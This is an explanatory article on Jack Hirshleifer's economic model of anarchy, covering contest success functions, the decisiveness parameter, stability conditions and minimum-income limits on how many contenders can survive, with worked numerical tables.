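# Hirshleifer's conditions for stable anarchy and for its collapse into a single dominant power

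## What anarchy means, and what can replace it

In the economics of conflict, anarchy is a system in which actors seize and defend resources with no authority above them. Sovereign states and many animals live in such a system. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), the UCLA economist Jack Hirshleifer used a mathematical model to study when anarchy lasts and when it gives way to something else. In his model, it lasts only if fighting has strongly diminishing returns and the actors earn enough to survive.

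Hirshleifer opened the paper with five cases: states struggling for control of the world's resources, gangs fighting in Chicago during Prohibition, miners contending with claim jumpers in the California gold rush, animals defending territories, and male elephant seals fighting over groups of females. In each case, the parties want something scarce, they can use force to take it or keep it, and no higher authority settles their disputes. A bootlegger, for example, could not sue a rival who took over his streets. In Hirshleifer's model, each party is a contender, whether it is a seal, a gang or a state.

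### Anarchy, amorphy and hierarchy

Hirshleifer called anarchy a spontaneous order and rejected the everyday use of the word to mean disorder. He took the term "spontaneous order" from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who used it for a regular pattern that arises from many separate choices without anyone designing it. Competition among animals, for example, produces territories and dominance ranks. Tribes and nation-states have some form of law inside their borders, but their dealings with one another remain mainly anarchic and also show regularities that a theorist can analyse. An anarchy is stable if its pattern persists, even though the contenders may live poorly under it and waste a large part of their wealth on weapons.

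The California gold rush, as Boyce and Bruner describe it in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2009), shows how order can form without a state and then break down. When prospectors found gold in January 1848, California had only just passed from Mexico to the United States, and it became a state only in September 1850. Property rights in the goldfields had no legal foundation. The miners held meetings, set the size of a claim, usually by majority vote, and helped one another keep claim jumpers off, so long as the owner had marked his ground and was working it. Between 5,000 and 10,000 miners had come by the end of 1848, few enough that a newcomer could move to another stretch of river. Another 40,000 people arrived in 1849. Protecting a claim became harder, each miner had more reason to leave the guarding to others, and the arrangement collapsed. California courts later gave claims taken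 by jumpers the same standing as those of the first holders. No government backed the miners' meetings, but their cooperation already differed somewhat from the pure case in Hirshleifer's model, where every contender relies on its own force.

Anarchy in the strict sense requires contenders to hold resources, so Hirshleifer distinguished it from amorphy, or absence of form, in which contenders use resources on the move and nobody holds or defends any. Biologists had already drawn the same distinction between scramble competition, where rivals race to consume a resource, and interference competition, where they keep one another away from it. Hirshleifer's example of amorphy is fish in the open sea, which do not defend territories because their food moves and would soon leave any patch of water they guarded. The fish still compete, since what one eats another cannot, but they have no possessions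 to fight over. Boyce and Bruner model a similar contrast in human society. Their hunter-gatherers consume food as they find it, which leaves little to steal, while their farmers store corn in granaries and so have a reason to arm.

In a hierarchy, one actor or institution rules the others. Hierarchy can arise by conquest or by agreement, and economists described both routes in the 1970s. According to Powell and Stringham's *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy* (2009), Gordon Tullock expected those better at using force to overpower the weak and impose a government. James Buchanan thought people would contract to create a state because they could not commit to common rules without an external enforcer.

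A hierarchy need not end anarchy altogether. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in their survey *Economics of Conflict*, observe that traditional hierarchical rule tends to reduce conflict within the realm and shift it to conflict between rulers. A kingdom can thus be a hierarchy to its subjects and a single contender in a larger anarchy of kingdoms, so whether anarchy has broken down depends on which contenders one considers.

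### Producing and fighting

A contender under anarchy can use its resources to produce, by farming its land or grazing its territory, or to fight, both to acquire resources and to defend what it has. The fraction it spends on fighting is its fighting share, f. A contender that puts 30 of its 100 units of resources into fighting has f = 0.3 and has 70 units left for production. Fighting includes attack, defence and preparation, so the upkeep of a garrison counts even if the garrison never fires a shot. In the introduction to *The Dark Side of the Force*, a collection of his articles, Hirshleifer extended the idea to lawsuits, strikes and manoeuvres for promotion, which usually involve no violence. Production increases the contenders' combined total, while fighting only redistributes it and uses some of it up.

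All the contenders together would therefore do better if none of them armed, but they cannot achieve this by signing a treaty. *Anarchy* (Skaperdas 2005) starts from the premise that, with no court or police above them, the parties must enforce any contract themselves, ultimately by threatening force. They would therefore need weapons to enforce an agreement to give up weapons. Even a contender with no wish to rob anyone has to decide how much to spend on defence.

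Economists came to this choice late and discovered it more than once. The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo modelled it in 1954, in a book about why some regions are so much richer than others. The University of Oslo's *Main research areas* credits the book with anticipating later research on strategic behaviour between countries, but the model had no discernible influence at the time. Grossman, in *The Creation of Effective Property Rights*, calls it a canonical treatment that several later authors reinvented. One reinvention came out of a workshop on life without a state, which Winston Bush organised in 1972 at the Center for Study of Public Choice, an American research group. In 1974 Bush and Lawrence Mayer published a model in which people can spend effort on taking from one another, and which settles into what they called a natural equilibrium. Bush had argued that people in anarchy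 put too much effort into predation, which leaves everyone worse off, and that they would gain by agreeing on rules. He was unsure how stable anarchy could be in the long run.

In 1988 Hirshleifer began publishing on the choice between production and appropriation. In the 1995 paper he drew on Bush and Mayer, among others, and made the stability of anarchy his main subject.

### How force turns into shares

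To say anything about stability, the model needs a rule that connects fighting with its results. A contest success function is such a rule: it turns the contenders' fighting efforts into shares of the prize or chances of winning it. Hirshleifer used the ratio form, which for two contenders is

p1/p2 = (F1/F2)^m

where F1 and F2 are the fighting efforts, p1 and p2 are the resulting shares, and the exponent m is the decisiveness of fighting. (An alternative, the difference form, makes the outcome depend on the gap between the forces.) If m is zero, force has no effect and the two always split the prize evenly. As m rises, a given lead in force becomes a larger lead in outcome. When one side has twice the force of the other, the split is 59 to 41 at m = 0.5, 67 to 33 at m = 1, and 80 to 20 at m = 2. The table adds a slight lead and an overwhelming one.

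| Ratio of forces | Shares at m = 0.5 | Shares at m = 1 | Shares at m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1 | 51 to 49 | 52 to 48 | 55 to 45 |
| 2 to 1 | 59 to 41 | 67 to 33 | 80 to 20 |
| 10 to 1 | 76 to 24 | 91 to 9 | 99 to 1 |

The left-hand column of shares shows strongly diminishing returns. At m = 0.5, a contender that starts with forces equal to its rival's and doubles its effort gains only 9 percentage points, and even with ten times the rival's force it leaves the rival almost a quarter of the prize. At m = 2, doubling effort gains 30 points, and a tenfold lead wins practically the whole prize.

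The rule extends to any number N of contenders. Contender i receives

p_i = F_i^m / (F_1^m + F_2^m + … + F_N^m)

If three contenders have forces of 2, 1 and 1, the strongest gets 41 per cent at m = 0.5, 50 per cent at m = 1 and 67 per cent at m = 2. The odds between any two contenders depend only on the forces of those two. This simplifies the mathematics, but it also means that the formula by itself cannot represent an ally who helps the weaker side.

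One can read p as a share of a divided prize or as the probability of winning the whole prize. Skaperdas points out that the two readings are equivalent for a risk-neutral contender, one that values an even chance of the whole prize as much as a certain half. They are not equivalent for animals that would starve after a single loss or for governments facing a ruinous war, and in those cases it is safer to read p as a share.

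Skaperdas suggests that fighting was more decisive, and m therefore higher, with the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years War than with the feudal levies of medieval Europe. The parameter m can also be interpreted in terms of luck. Suppose that luck multiplies each side's force by a random factor and that the larger product wins. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report a proof that, for a suitable distribution of luck, this gives exactly the ratio form, with a higher m corresponding to less luck. Neither interpretation provides a value for m. Garfinkel and Skaperdas, writing in 2006, knew of no empirical estimates of such functions, so an argument that some real conflict had m above or below a given value rested on judgement about the weapons and the terrain.

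### Equilibrium and breakdown

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each contender, such that no contender can do better by changing its choice while the others keep theirs. In a model of anarchy, each contender chooses how much to spend on fighting.

In Skaperdas's two-country model, for example, each country divides its resources between guns and butter, and the two then share all the butter according to the ratio form. Suppose each has 100 units of resources, a unit of resources yields a unit of butter, and the decisiveness parameter m is 1. In equilibrium both spend 50 on guns, produce 50 of butter and end up with 50. If one cuts its guns to 40 while the other stays at 50, total butter rises to 110 but its share falls to 44 per cent, and it gets about 49. If it instead raises them to 60, its share grows to 55 per cent but total butter falls to 90, so it again gets about 49.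 With no guns at all, each country would have 100, but this is not an equilibrium under the ratio form, because a country that alone kept a single unit of guns would collect all 199 units of butter. Higher decisiveness increases the waste, with each country spending 33 on guns at m = 0.5 and 67 at m = 2.

Elephant seals do not make these calculations, so for animals we have to assume that natural selection has favoured roughly the behaviour that a calculating contender would choose.

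An equilibrium may not last. It exists if no contender wants to move from it, but it is stable only if the contenders also return to it after a disturbance such as a bad harvest, a lucky raid or the death of a commander. The distinction matters especially in Hirshleifer's model because the contenders fight over the resource base itself, the land or hunting ground that will supply their next round of fighting. Suppose two equal contenders share a valley and one gains a few fields by luck. The extra fields can support extra fighters. If those fighters win still more fields, which support still more fighters, the even division was unstable. If they are too few to hold all the new ground, the border moves back toward the even division.

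Which of these happens depends on the decisiveness of fighting, m. One of Hirshleifer's conditions for stable anarchy is that m must be below 1, so that a lead in resources shrinks rather than grows. The other is that the income each contender has left after fighting must not fall below its viability minimum, y, the lowest income on which it can survive.

An anarchy can fail through instability or inadequate income. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken 2006) restates this result and notes that it concerns unitary actors, contenders that each behave as a single decision-maker. For such actors, the breakdown is abrupt. Either failure can occur without the other. Contenders on rich land may all live well above the minimum income and still lose everything to one of them if their weapons are decisive enough. On poor land, they can starve even when their weapons are too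 indecisive for anyone to gain a lasting lead.

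## Decisiveness: why the contest parameter must be below one

Like the neighbours in the valley example, Hirshleifer's contenders struggle to "conquer and defend durable resources" (quoted in Dowd 1997, *Anarchy, Warfare, and Social Order*). Durability matters because a captured field feeds a raider's fighters every year, rather than for one season as stolen grain does.

### From one round to the next

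Let R1 and R2 be the resources of two contenders, and let f1 and f2 be their fighting shares. If one unit of resources buys one unit of force, the first contender's fighting effort is F1 = f1 × R1. The contest success function then divides the whole resource base between the two, and after the round their resources stand in the ratio

new R1/R2 = (F1/F2)^m = (f1R1 / f2R2)^m

If both contenders have the same fighting share, f1 and f2 cancel, and each round raises the ratio of their resources to the power m. A contender with 10 per cent more land than its rival can then field 10 per cent more force. At m = 0.5, it wins only about 5 per cent more land than its rival gets, so it loses some of the land it had. At m = 1.2, it wins about 12 per cent more and enters the next round with a larger lead.

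The table shows the ratio of resources over 20 rounds. The first two cases start with a lead of 4 to 1, and the last starts with a lead of 1.1 to 1.

| Rounds fought | m = 0.5 | m = 0.9 | m = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.48 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 3.07 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 1.04 | 2.27 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.62 | 1.80 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 39 |

At m = 0.5 the lead of 4 to 1 has almost gone after five rounds. At m = 0.9 it also disappears eventually, but it takes between six and seven rounds to fall to 2 to 1, and further accidents may well happen in the meantime. At m = 1.2 a lead grows slowly at first and then rapidly. A lead of 10 per cent grows to only 27 per cent in five rounds, so an observer might think the system fairly steady at that point. After 20 rounds the leader has over 97 per cent of all resources, and after 25 rounds its lead is nearly 9,000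 to 1.

The borderline case, m = 1, is also unstable, because nothing pulls the contenders back after a disturbance. A lead neither grows nor shrinks on its own, so if luck shifts the border a little in every round, the shifts add up and eventually push one contender below any given level of resources.

These results also hold for more than two contenders, because under the ratio form every pair follows the same rule whatever the others do. If three contenders devote equal shares of their resources to fighting, start with 34, 33 and 33 per cent of the land, and m is 1.2, the first eventually takes all of it.

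The threshold also explains why Hirshleifer required strongly diminishing returns to fighting. At m = 1, returns already diminish in the ordinary sense. Against a rival with a force of 100, a contender that raises its own force from 100 to 200 adds 17 percentage points to its share, and the next 100 adds only 8. But a lead shrinks only if a contender with twice its rival's force gets less than twice its rival's share, which requires m to be below 1.

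### When one contender fights harder

Contenders may also differ in how much of their resources they put into fighting. In a steady state the ratio of resources is the same before and after a round, so we can set the two sides of the equation above equal and solve:

R1/R2 = (f1/f2)^(m/(1−m))

At m = 0.5 the exponent m/(1−m) is 1, so a contender that devotes twice its rival's share of resources to fighting ends up with twice its rival's resources. If the two start level, the first round brings the contender to 1.41 times its rival's resources. The extra resources support extra force, which raises the ratio to 1.68 in the second round and 1.83 in the third. The gains keep shrinking as the ratio approaches 2.

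The exponent is the sum of these successive gains. Doubling the fighting share multiplies the resource ratio by 2^m in the first round, by a further 2^(m²) in the second, by 2^(m³) in the third, and so on. The series m + m² + m³ + … sums to m/(1−m) if m is below 1. If m is 1 or more, the series has no finite sum, and the harder fighter's lead grows without limit.

The sum becomes large well before m reaches 1. At m = 0.8 the exponent is 4, so a contender with twice its rival's fighting share ends with 16 times the resources. At m = 0.9 the exponent is 9 and the ratio is 512. A fighting share just 10 per cent above the rival's brings 2.4 times the rival's resources at m = 0.9, against 1.1 times at m = 0.5. An anarchy just below the threshold is stable in the technical sense, since the contenders return to the steady state after a disturbance, but it can be so unequal that it looks much like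 hegemony. The contenders can also take many rounds to reach the steady state. At m = 0.9, the contender with double the fighting share has 58 times its rival's resources after ten rounds, far short of 512.

Above the threshold the formula still gives a steady state, but an unstable one. Suppose m = 1.2 and a contender has twice its rival's fighting share. The exponent is now −6, so the formula gives a resource ratio of 1 to 64. At that ratio, the contender's greater effort is just enough to keep the division the same from round to round. If it starts with slightly more, it eventually takes everything, and if it starts with slightly less, it loses everything.

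Starting positions therefore matter much more above the threshold. Below it, a contender that loses nine-tenths of its land in a war will recover if it can survive on what remains and keeps up the share of its resources it devotes to fighting. Above it, the outcome of one lost war may decide the outcome of all later ones. However, Hausken finds that groups whose members can leave the fighting to others may be stable even above the threshold.

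Dowd accepted that a violent order is fragile, but not that it must give way to conquest or some other authority. Fighting is costly, he argued, so the parties have a reason to agree on rules or go to an arbitrator. They can enforce the arbitrator's decision themselves, for example by refusing to deal with anyone who ignores it. Merchants in medieval Europe ran their own courts on this basis. One of them, a fish wholesaler called John of Homing, sold a load of herring that contained sticklebacks and rotten fish. He made good the difference because other merchants would otherwise have stopped trading with him.

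This objection is fair, since the model's list of outcomes omits a peaceful order without a ruler. But ostracism works on people who expect to need one another's trade for years. When m is above 1, a contender with a growing lead can expect to own the others' goods before long, so it has less reason to fear losing their trade. Dowd's merchants could hardly have conquered one another, so their courts are better evidence about places where force is indecisive than about places where it is decisive.

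### How much each contender fights

So far the fighting shares have been fixed numbers. In an equilibrium each contender chooses its own, and below the threshold we can work out what it will choose. Suppose that each contender picks a fighting share for the long run, takes the others' shares as given and wants the highest steady income. Suppose also that there are constant returns, so that each unit of resources left over from fighting yields one unit of income. The first contender's income is then

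Y1 = (1 − f1) × R1

Raising f1 has a cost and a benefit. If f1 goes up by 1 per cent, the resources left for production go down by f1/(1−f1) per cent. Against this, the contender's steady-state resources relative to each rival's go up by m/(1−m) per cent. Its share of the total rises by less, because a contender that already has half of everything can gain only from the other half. With N equal contenders each holds 1/N of the total, and the gain is m/(1−m) multiplied by (N−1)/N. The contender stops raising its fighting share when the cost equals the benefit:

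f/(1−f) = [m/(1−m)] × (N−1)/N

which gives

f = m(N−1)/(N−m)

As a contender raises its fighting share, each further increase loses it more and gains it less, so the loss and gain balance at only one point.

With two contenders and m = 2/3, the formula gives f = 1/2. If the whole resource base is 100 units, each contender holds 50, spends 25 on fighting and has an income of 25. Neither can earn more by changing its fighting share alone. A contender that raised its share to 0.6 would hold 59 units but use only 40 per cent of them for production, earning 23.6. If it cut its share to 0.4, it would hold 39 units and earn 23.4. Each would earn 50 if neither fought, so the contest uses up half the income the resources could produce.

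The next table compares these fighting shares with those in Skaperdas's guns-and-butter model, where two countries fight over what they have produced and then consume it.

| Decisiveness (m) | Fighting share, contest over land | Fighting share, contest over butter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 18% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 33% |
| 2/3 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 67% | 44% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 47% |

Two differences between the models explain the gap, and they work in opposite directions. In the contest over butter, a country that turns butter into guns loses only part of that butter, because its rival would have taken the rest anyway. In the contest over land, each contender keeps what it grows on the land it holds, so it loses the full amount it gives up to fight, and it fights less when m is low. But land won in one round also helps a contender win more land in the next, and this second effect outweighs the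 first as m rises.

When the decisiveness parameter m equals 1, countries fighting over butter spend half their resources on guns, while the share spent by contenders fighting over land approaches 100 per cent as m approaches 1. For two contenders at m = 1.2, the formula gives an impossible fighting share of 150 per cent, and no steady anarchy exists. Contenders who need some minimum income will fall short of it before m reaches 1, because fighting leaves them almost nothing to live on when m is just below 1. The fighting share f also rises with the number of contenders N, approaching m as N grows.

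### A similar condition in one-shot contests

Much of the literature on contests assumes that m is at most 1, often for technical reasons, as Garfinkel and Skaperdas note. This assumption concerns whether an equilibrium exists in a one-time contest and is separate from the stability threshold.

The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* set out a contest of this kind. Two nations dispute an outside resource, and each pays for its war effort from its own wealth, which the other cannot take. If m is 1, and the nations fight equally well, and a unit of effort costs one unit of wealth, then each spends a quarter of the prize's value, however unequal their wealth, as long as the poorer nation can afford it. For a prize of 100, each spends 25, has an even chance of winning and comes out 25 ahead on average.

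For other values of m, the spending at which neither nation would want to make a small change is m/4 of the prize. At m = 1.5, each spends 37.5 and gains 12.5 on average. At m = 2, each spends 50 and gains nothing on average. At m = 3, each would have to spend 75 for an even chance of winning 100, so either would do better to spend nothing. But if one spends nothing, the other needs only a token force to win, and the first would then want to field a slightly larger one. The contest therefore has no pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which each side chooses a single spending level instead of randomising.

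With two contenders, the problem arises when m is above 2. With N equal contenders, it arises when m is above N/(N−1), which is 1.5 for three contenders and 1.11 for ten, and approaches 1 as N grows. Assuming that m is at most 1 therefore avoids the problem for any number of contenders.

At m = 1.5, two nations could fight every year over a fresh prize of 100 and consume what they won. Their contest has an equilibrium, and neither nation's lead would build from year to year. If they fought instead over the land that feeds their armies, even the smallest lead would grow until one of them held everything. Setting m to exactly 1 satisfies the usual technical condition but not the stability condition.

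### What decisiveness stands for

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, called m the mass effect parameter, because it measures how much having the larger force helps. Garfinkel and Skaperdas prefer "effectiveness", which can mislead because m does not measure how good anyone's soldiers are. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* separates fighting skill from m by giving skill its own coefficient, which multiplies one side's odds. However skilled two armies are, numbers may hardly count or may decide the outcome, depending on the ground where they meet.

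A lasting difference in skill changes the steady state but not the threshold. Suppose one contender would win 60 per cent of the resources with equal forces, so that its odds are always 1.5 times what the forces alone would give. If both contenders devote the same share of their resources to fighting, the more skilled one ends up with 2.25 times its rival's resources at m = 0.5, and with 58 times at m = 0.9. In both cases the division returns to that ratio after a disturbance, because m is below one.

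Fortification is harder to place. It seems natural to say that castles lower m and that siege artillery raises it, in line with Skaperdas's comparison of feudal levies with the armies of the Thirty Years War. Behind a wall, a small garrison can hold out against a much larger army, and a gun that breaks the wall makes the army's size count again. But Garfinkel and Skaperdas represent a defender's advantage with a parameter of its own, φ (phi), the defender's chance of winning when forces are equal:

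p1 = φF1^m / (φF1^m + (1−φ)F2^m)

If φ is 0.75, the defender has odds of 3 to 1 at equal strength. For an even chance, the attacker needs nine times the defender's force at m = 0.5, three times at m = 1 and 1.7 times at m = 2. The same wall therefore protects much less where fighting is decisive.

An advantage of this sort differs from superior skill because each contender has it on its own ground. Two neighbours with strong walls may be safe from each other even if m is above 1, because neither has enough of a lead to make an attack worthwhile. Hirshleifer's basic equation cannot represent this, since it pools all the land each round and divides it again according to total force. Anyone who applies the model to fortified contenders has to represent the walls by a lower m, which is at best an approximation.

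Contenders may never stake everything in one round, since wars usually change the ownership of only a few provinces. If they risk only a tenth of their holdings in each round, everything slows down but the threshold for m stays the same. At m = 1.2, a small lead then grows by about 2 per cent per round instead of 20 per cent, so it takes about 35 rounds to double instead of four. The even division is still unstable, so a long period without any great conquest is weak evidence that m is below 1.

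Land that nobody can ever take, by contrast, raises the limit on m. Two contenders might each have a mountain stronghold containing a tenth of all resources, permanently out of the other's reach, and fight over the remaining 80 per cent. However badly the loser does on the plain, its stronghold still supports some force. The even division is now stable as long as 0.8 × m is below 1, which means m must be below 1.25. If each stronghold contained a quarter of all resources, the limit would be 2. So the requirement that m be below 1 is exact only when all resources are open to conquest, and geography can make an anarchy more durable than one would expect from the weapons alone.

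### Estimating it

Taking logarithms of the ratio form gives a simple recipe:

log(p1/p2) = m × log(F1/F2)

One can estimate m by comparing the odds of success with the ratio of forces over many contests. If armies with twice the enemy's force win 80 per cent of the time, their odds are 4 to 1 and m is 2. If they win 67 per cent of the time, m is 1, and at 60 per cent it is about 0.6. Since Garfinkel and Skaperdas wrote their survey, economists have fitted contest success functions to records of battles in seventeenth-century Europe and in the Second World War.

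Estimates of m from such records can be biased because commanders choose when to fight. An outnumbered general who can retreat will usually fight only where the ground or surprise is in his favour, so the smaller army has some hidden advantage in too many of the recorded battles. This makes numbers look less important than they are and biases the estimate of m downward. Headcounts also leave out training and equipment. If the larger armies in a sample also tended to be better trained and equipped, this would bias the estimate upward.

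A more serious difficulty is that the stability condition concerns shares of the resource base over a whole round of conflict, and a battle is only part of a round. Suppose that m is 0.5 in each battle and that one side has twice the other's force. The stronger side has a 59 per cent chance of winning any single battle. If the first side to win four battles wins the war, and the ratio of forces stays the same throughout, the stronger side has a 68 per cent chance of winning the war. Those odds, about 2.1 to 1, correspond to an m of 1.1. Luck matters less over a series of battles than in one, and here the difference is enough to raise m above 1, provided that the winner of the war takes all the resources. If the winner takes only a border province, the consequences are far milder. We therefore cannot tell from battles alone whether m is above or below 1 for an anarchy as a whole.

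We could also estimate m from military spending. Rearranging the formula for the fighting share gives m = fN/(N−1+f). If two equal rivals each put 5 per cent of their resources into fighting, the implied m is about 0.1, far below the threshold. This estimate assumes that the model describes the rivals correctly in every other respect. They might spend so little because they have a treaty or a common ally, or because neither could gain by attacking the other's fortifications. In that case, we could infer little from their low spending about how decisive a war between them would be.

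### Whether one number is enough

The ratio form gives a contest the same m at every ratio of forces. Hirshleifer pointed out in 1989 that this fits military experience poorly. He argued that a commander gains most when his army goes from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. The gain from each extra soldier should therefore rise until the two forces are equal and fall after that. In the ratio form, this gain never rises if m is below 1, and if m is above 1 it always stops rising before the forces are equal. Against a force of 100 at m = 3, for example, it stops rising at a force of 79.

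Hirshleifer cited Frederick Lanchester's 1916 equations of combat, in which the larger force, after adjusting for quality, is certain to win. This corresponds to an infinitely high m. He also cited T. N. Dupuy's 1987 study of fighting between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, which found curves whose steepest point was close to equal forces. Dupuy attributed the small displacement to the greater effectiveness of German units. Both sources suggest that single battles between nearly equal armies are highly decisive. If anarchies of armed states have nonetheless lasted, it is probably because of what happens between the battle and the division of resources, such as the difficulty of occupying territory, or because some resources stay out of reach.

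Hirshleifer's alternative was the difference form, in which

p1 = 1 / (1 + exp[k(F2 − F1)])

and k measures how much a given gap in force matters. This curve is steepest exactly at equal forces, and it leaves something to a side that does not fight at all. Peace, which the ratio form rules out, can therefore be an equilibrium. If two parties each value a prize at 100 and k is 0.04, neither gains by being the first to arm. One side may also submit. When one party values the prize at 400 and the other still values it at 100, the first spends about 66 and the second spends nothing, yet keeps 7 per cent. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited an open, uniform battlefield with full information and weapons that never lose their effectiveness. He expected the difference form to do better where the loser has places of refuge and the winner gets tired or distracted.

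The stability condition also depends on the form of the contest. When two contenders with equal and fixed fighting shares fight over durable resources under the difference form, the contest near an even division behaves like a ratio contest with m = kT/2, where T is their combined force. If T = 100 and k = 0.01, m is 0.5 and the even division is stable. If k rises to 0.04, m is 2 and a small lead grows. Raising T has the same effect as raising k, so an arms race that doubles both sides' forces can destabilise an even division under the difference form, though it has no effect under the ratio form.

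The stronger contender's lead also stops growing before it controls everything. Under the difference form, the gap in force can never exceed T, so the odds have an upper limit, and decisiveness falls as the contest becomes more lopsided. At k = 0.04 and T = 100, the division settles at about 98 to 2. The weaker contender's land then stops shrinking, and it survives if it can live on what remains of its 2 per cent of the resources after defence.

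## Minimum income: how many contenders an anarchy can support

Hirshleifer's second condition for a lasting anarchy is that each contender's income is at least the viability minimum, y. Even contenders of equal strength can fall below it. For an animal, y is the food it needs to stay alive. For a gang or a state, we can think of it as the revenue below which the members desert or the government collapses.

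Suppose N equal contenders fight over a resource base of R units, and each unit left over from fighting yields one unit of income. Each contender holds R/N and spends the fraction f = m(N−1)/(N−m) on fighting, as derived above. The fraction left for production is

1 − f = N(1−m)/(N−m)

Multiplying this by R/N gives the income of each contender:

Y = R(1−m)/(N−m)

All N contenders can survive only if Y is at least y. Solving for N gives the largest number the anarchy can support:

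N ≤ m + R(1−m)/y

The table shows income per contender when R is 100. The last row shows how many contenders can survive if each needs an income of 10.

| Contenders | m = 0 | m = 0.5 | m = 2/3 | m = 0.8 | m = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 33.3 | 25 | 16.7 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 20 | 14.3 | 9.1 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 25 | 14.3 | 10 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 20 | 11.1 | 7.7 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
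| 6 | 16.7 | 9.1 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Largest number at y = 10 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The land could feed ten contenders if force had no effect, five at m = 0.5, four at m = 2/3 and two at m = 0.8. At m = 0.9 it could not feed even two, although a lead in resources would still shrink from round to round.

For two contenders, the income condition requires m to be at most (R−2y)/(R−y), which is 0.89 in this example. With a minimum of 1 instead of 10, the limit rises to 0.99. The limit stays below 1 as long as the contenders need any income, and it is much lower on poor land. For example, if each contender needs 30 of the 100 units, two can survive only if m is at most 0.57.

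### Why newcomers make everyone poorer

A newcomer lowers incomes in two ways. Each contender holds a smaller share of the same resource base, and it devotes a larger fraction of that share to fighting because its rivals now hold more that it could capture.

Suppose a third contender joins two others at m = 0.5. Each holding shrinks from 50 units to 33.3, the fighting share rises from 33 to 40 per cent, and each contender's income falls from 33.3 to 20. If the fighting share had stayed at 33 per cent, income would have fallen only to 22.2. Smaller holdings therefore account for 11.1 units of the loss and harder fighting for 2.2. At m = 0.8, harder fighting accounts for about a quarter of the loss. The effect of harder fighting fades as the number of contenders grows, because the fighting share cannot rise above m.

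Newcomers may also bring resources with them. *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* (Hausken, 2005) compares contests in which they do with contests in which they don't. In the production model, each agent arrives with its own resources, and all of them fight over their combined output. If each brings 50 units and m is 0.5, income per agent is 33.3 with two agents, 25 with three and 16.7 with five. Resources per head stay at 50, so the decline comes entirely from harder fighting. If each agent needs at least 10 units to survive, these assumptions allow up to nine agents, whereas a fixed base of 100 supports only five.

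The rent-seeking model extends the contest over an outside prize, described above, to any number of agents. With a prize of 100 and m = 1, increasing the number of agents from two to five cuts each agent's net gain from 25 to 4. Each agent also spends less as the number grows, 16 instead of 25 in this example, because it can keep whatever it does not spend.

The formula for N assumes a fixed resource base, which is roughly the situation of miners crowding onto the same stretch of river. Settlers who clear new fields are closer to Hausken's producers because they add to the total, so the formula underestimates how many of them an anarchy can support.

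### Entry

If outsiders can enter freely and have nowhere better to go, they keep coming until one more would push incomes below the minimum. At m = 0.5, entry stops at five contenders, who earn 11.1 each. A sixth would reduce everyone's income to 9.1.

When outsiders can enter, better land brings more contenders but hardly any lasting gain in income. If R doubles to 200, the five contenders at first earn 22.2 each, but entry continues until there are ten, each earning 10.5. If outsiders could earn 15 elsewhere, entry would stop sooner. The original land would then support three contenders earning 20 each, since a fourth would earn only 14.3.

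Free entry also leaves contenders little protection against bad luck. Five contenders earning 11.1 each fall below the minimum income if the resource base shrinks by more than a tenth, while three contenders could still earn the minimum if it shrank by half.

Force in this model comes from resources, so a newcomer with no land has no force and wins nothing. When m is below 1, however, a small holding is enough to get in, for the same reason that a leader's advantage shrinks. Suppose four contenders hold about 25 units each, a newcomer starts with a hundredth as much as one of them, and all five spend 44 per cent of their resources on fighting. At m = 0.5, the newcomer has a tenth of an incumbent's holding after one round, almost a third after two, and three quarters after four.

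The newcomer's income stays below the minimum of 10 until the sixth round, so it needs outside supplies or savings to survive until then. The viability minimum therefore protects incumbents against small entrants that would otherwise eventually become their equals. A new contender formed when an existing one splits in two does not face this difficulty.

### When incomes fall below the minimum

In the model, a population with incomes below the minimum cannot keep its present number of contenders. The simplest way for the number to fall is for a contender to die or leave. If one of six contenders at m = 0.5 starves, the other five earn 11.1 each and the number stops falling. We cannot tell from the formula which one will starve, since all six are alike.

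Exit has a more drastic result at m = 0.9. Two contenders each earn 9.1, the most either can earn against a rival that spends 82 per cent of its resources on fighting, so neither can save itself by fighting less. If a small accident eliminates one of them first, the other keeps all 100 units. Insufficient income can thus leave a single contender in control even when fighting is not decisive enough for a lead to grow.

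Caruso, in *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*, describes a model by Reuveny and Maxwell (2001) in which exit happens gradually. Two groups live off one renewable resource, and the sizes of the groups and the resource change over time. The model has five steady states. In four, one or both groups have died out and there is no conflict; in the fifth, both survive and fight. The societies can flourish briefly and then decay, fighting over the resource throughout. Hirshleifer's model leaves out this danger because its resource base, R, is fixed and contenders cannot use it up.

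Contenders might merge instead. If six contenders at m = 0.5 form three pairs, each pair earns 20, exactly enough for two members. Merging reduces only the share spent on fighting, from 45 to 40 per cent, and the land still has to feed six. The model permits this outcome but does not predict it, because it treats every contender as a single decision-maker and does not explain how two of them would come to trust each other or divide their income.

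The same is true of subjection. At m = 0.9, a ruler who stopped the fighting at no cost could leave a subject with 10 units and keep 90. Both would be better off than under anarchy, where each earns 9.1. Extreme waste gives contenders a motive to accept a ruler or agree on common rules, but that alone is not enough to establish either.

Whether the contenders could return to amorphy depends partly on what the resources yield when nobody holds them. Six contenders who each need 10 could live by roaming only if the undefended resources yielded at least 60 in total. That is easier to imagine for fishing grounds than for grain fields, where anyone could take the crop before the sower harvested it. Amorphy also requires that nobody would gain by fencing off a piece.

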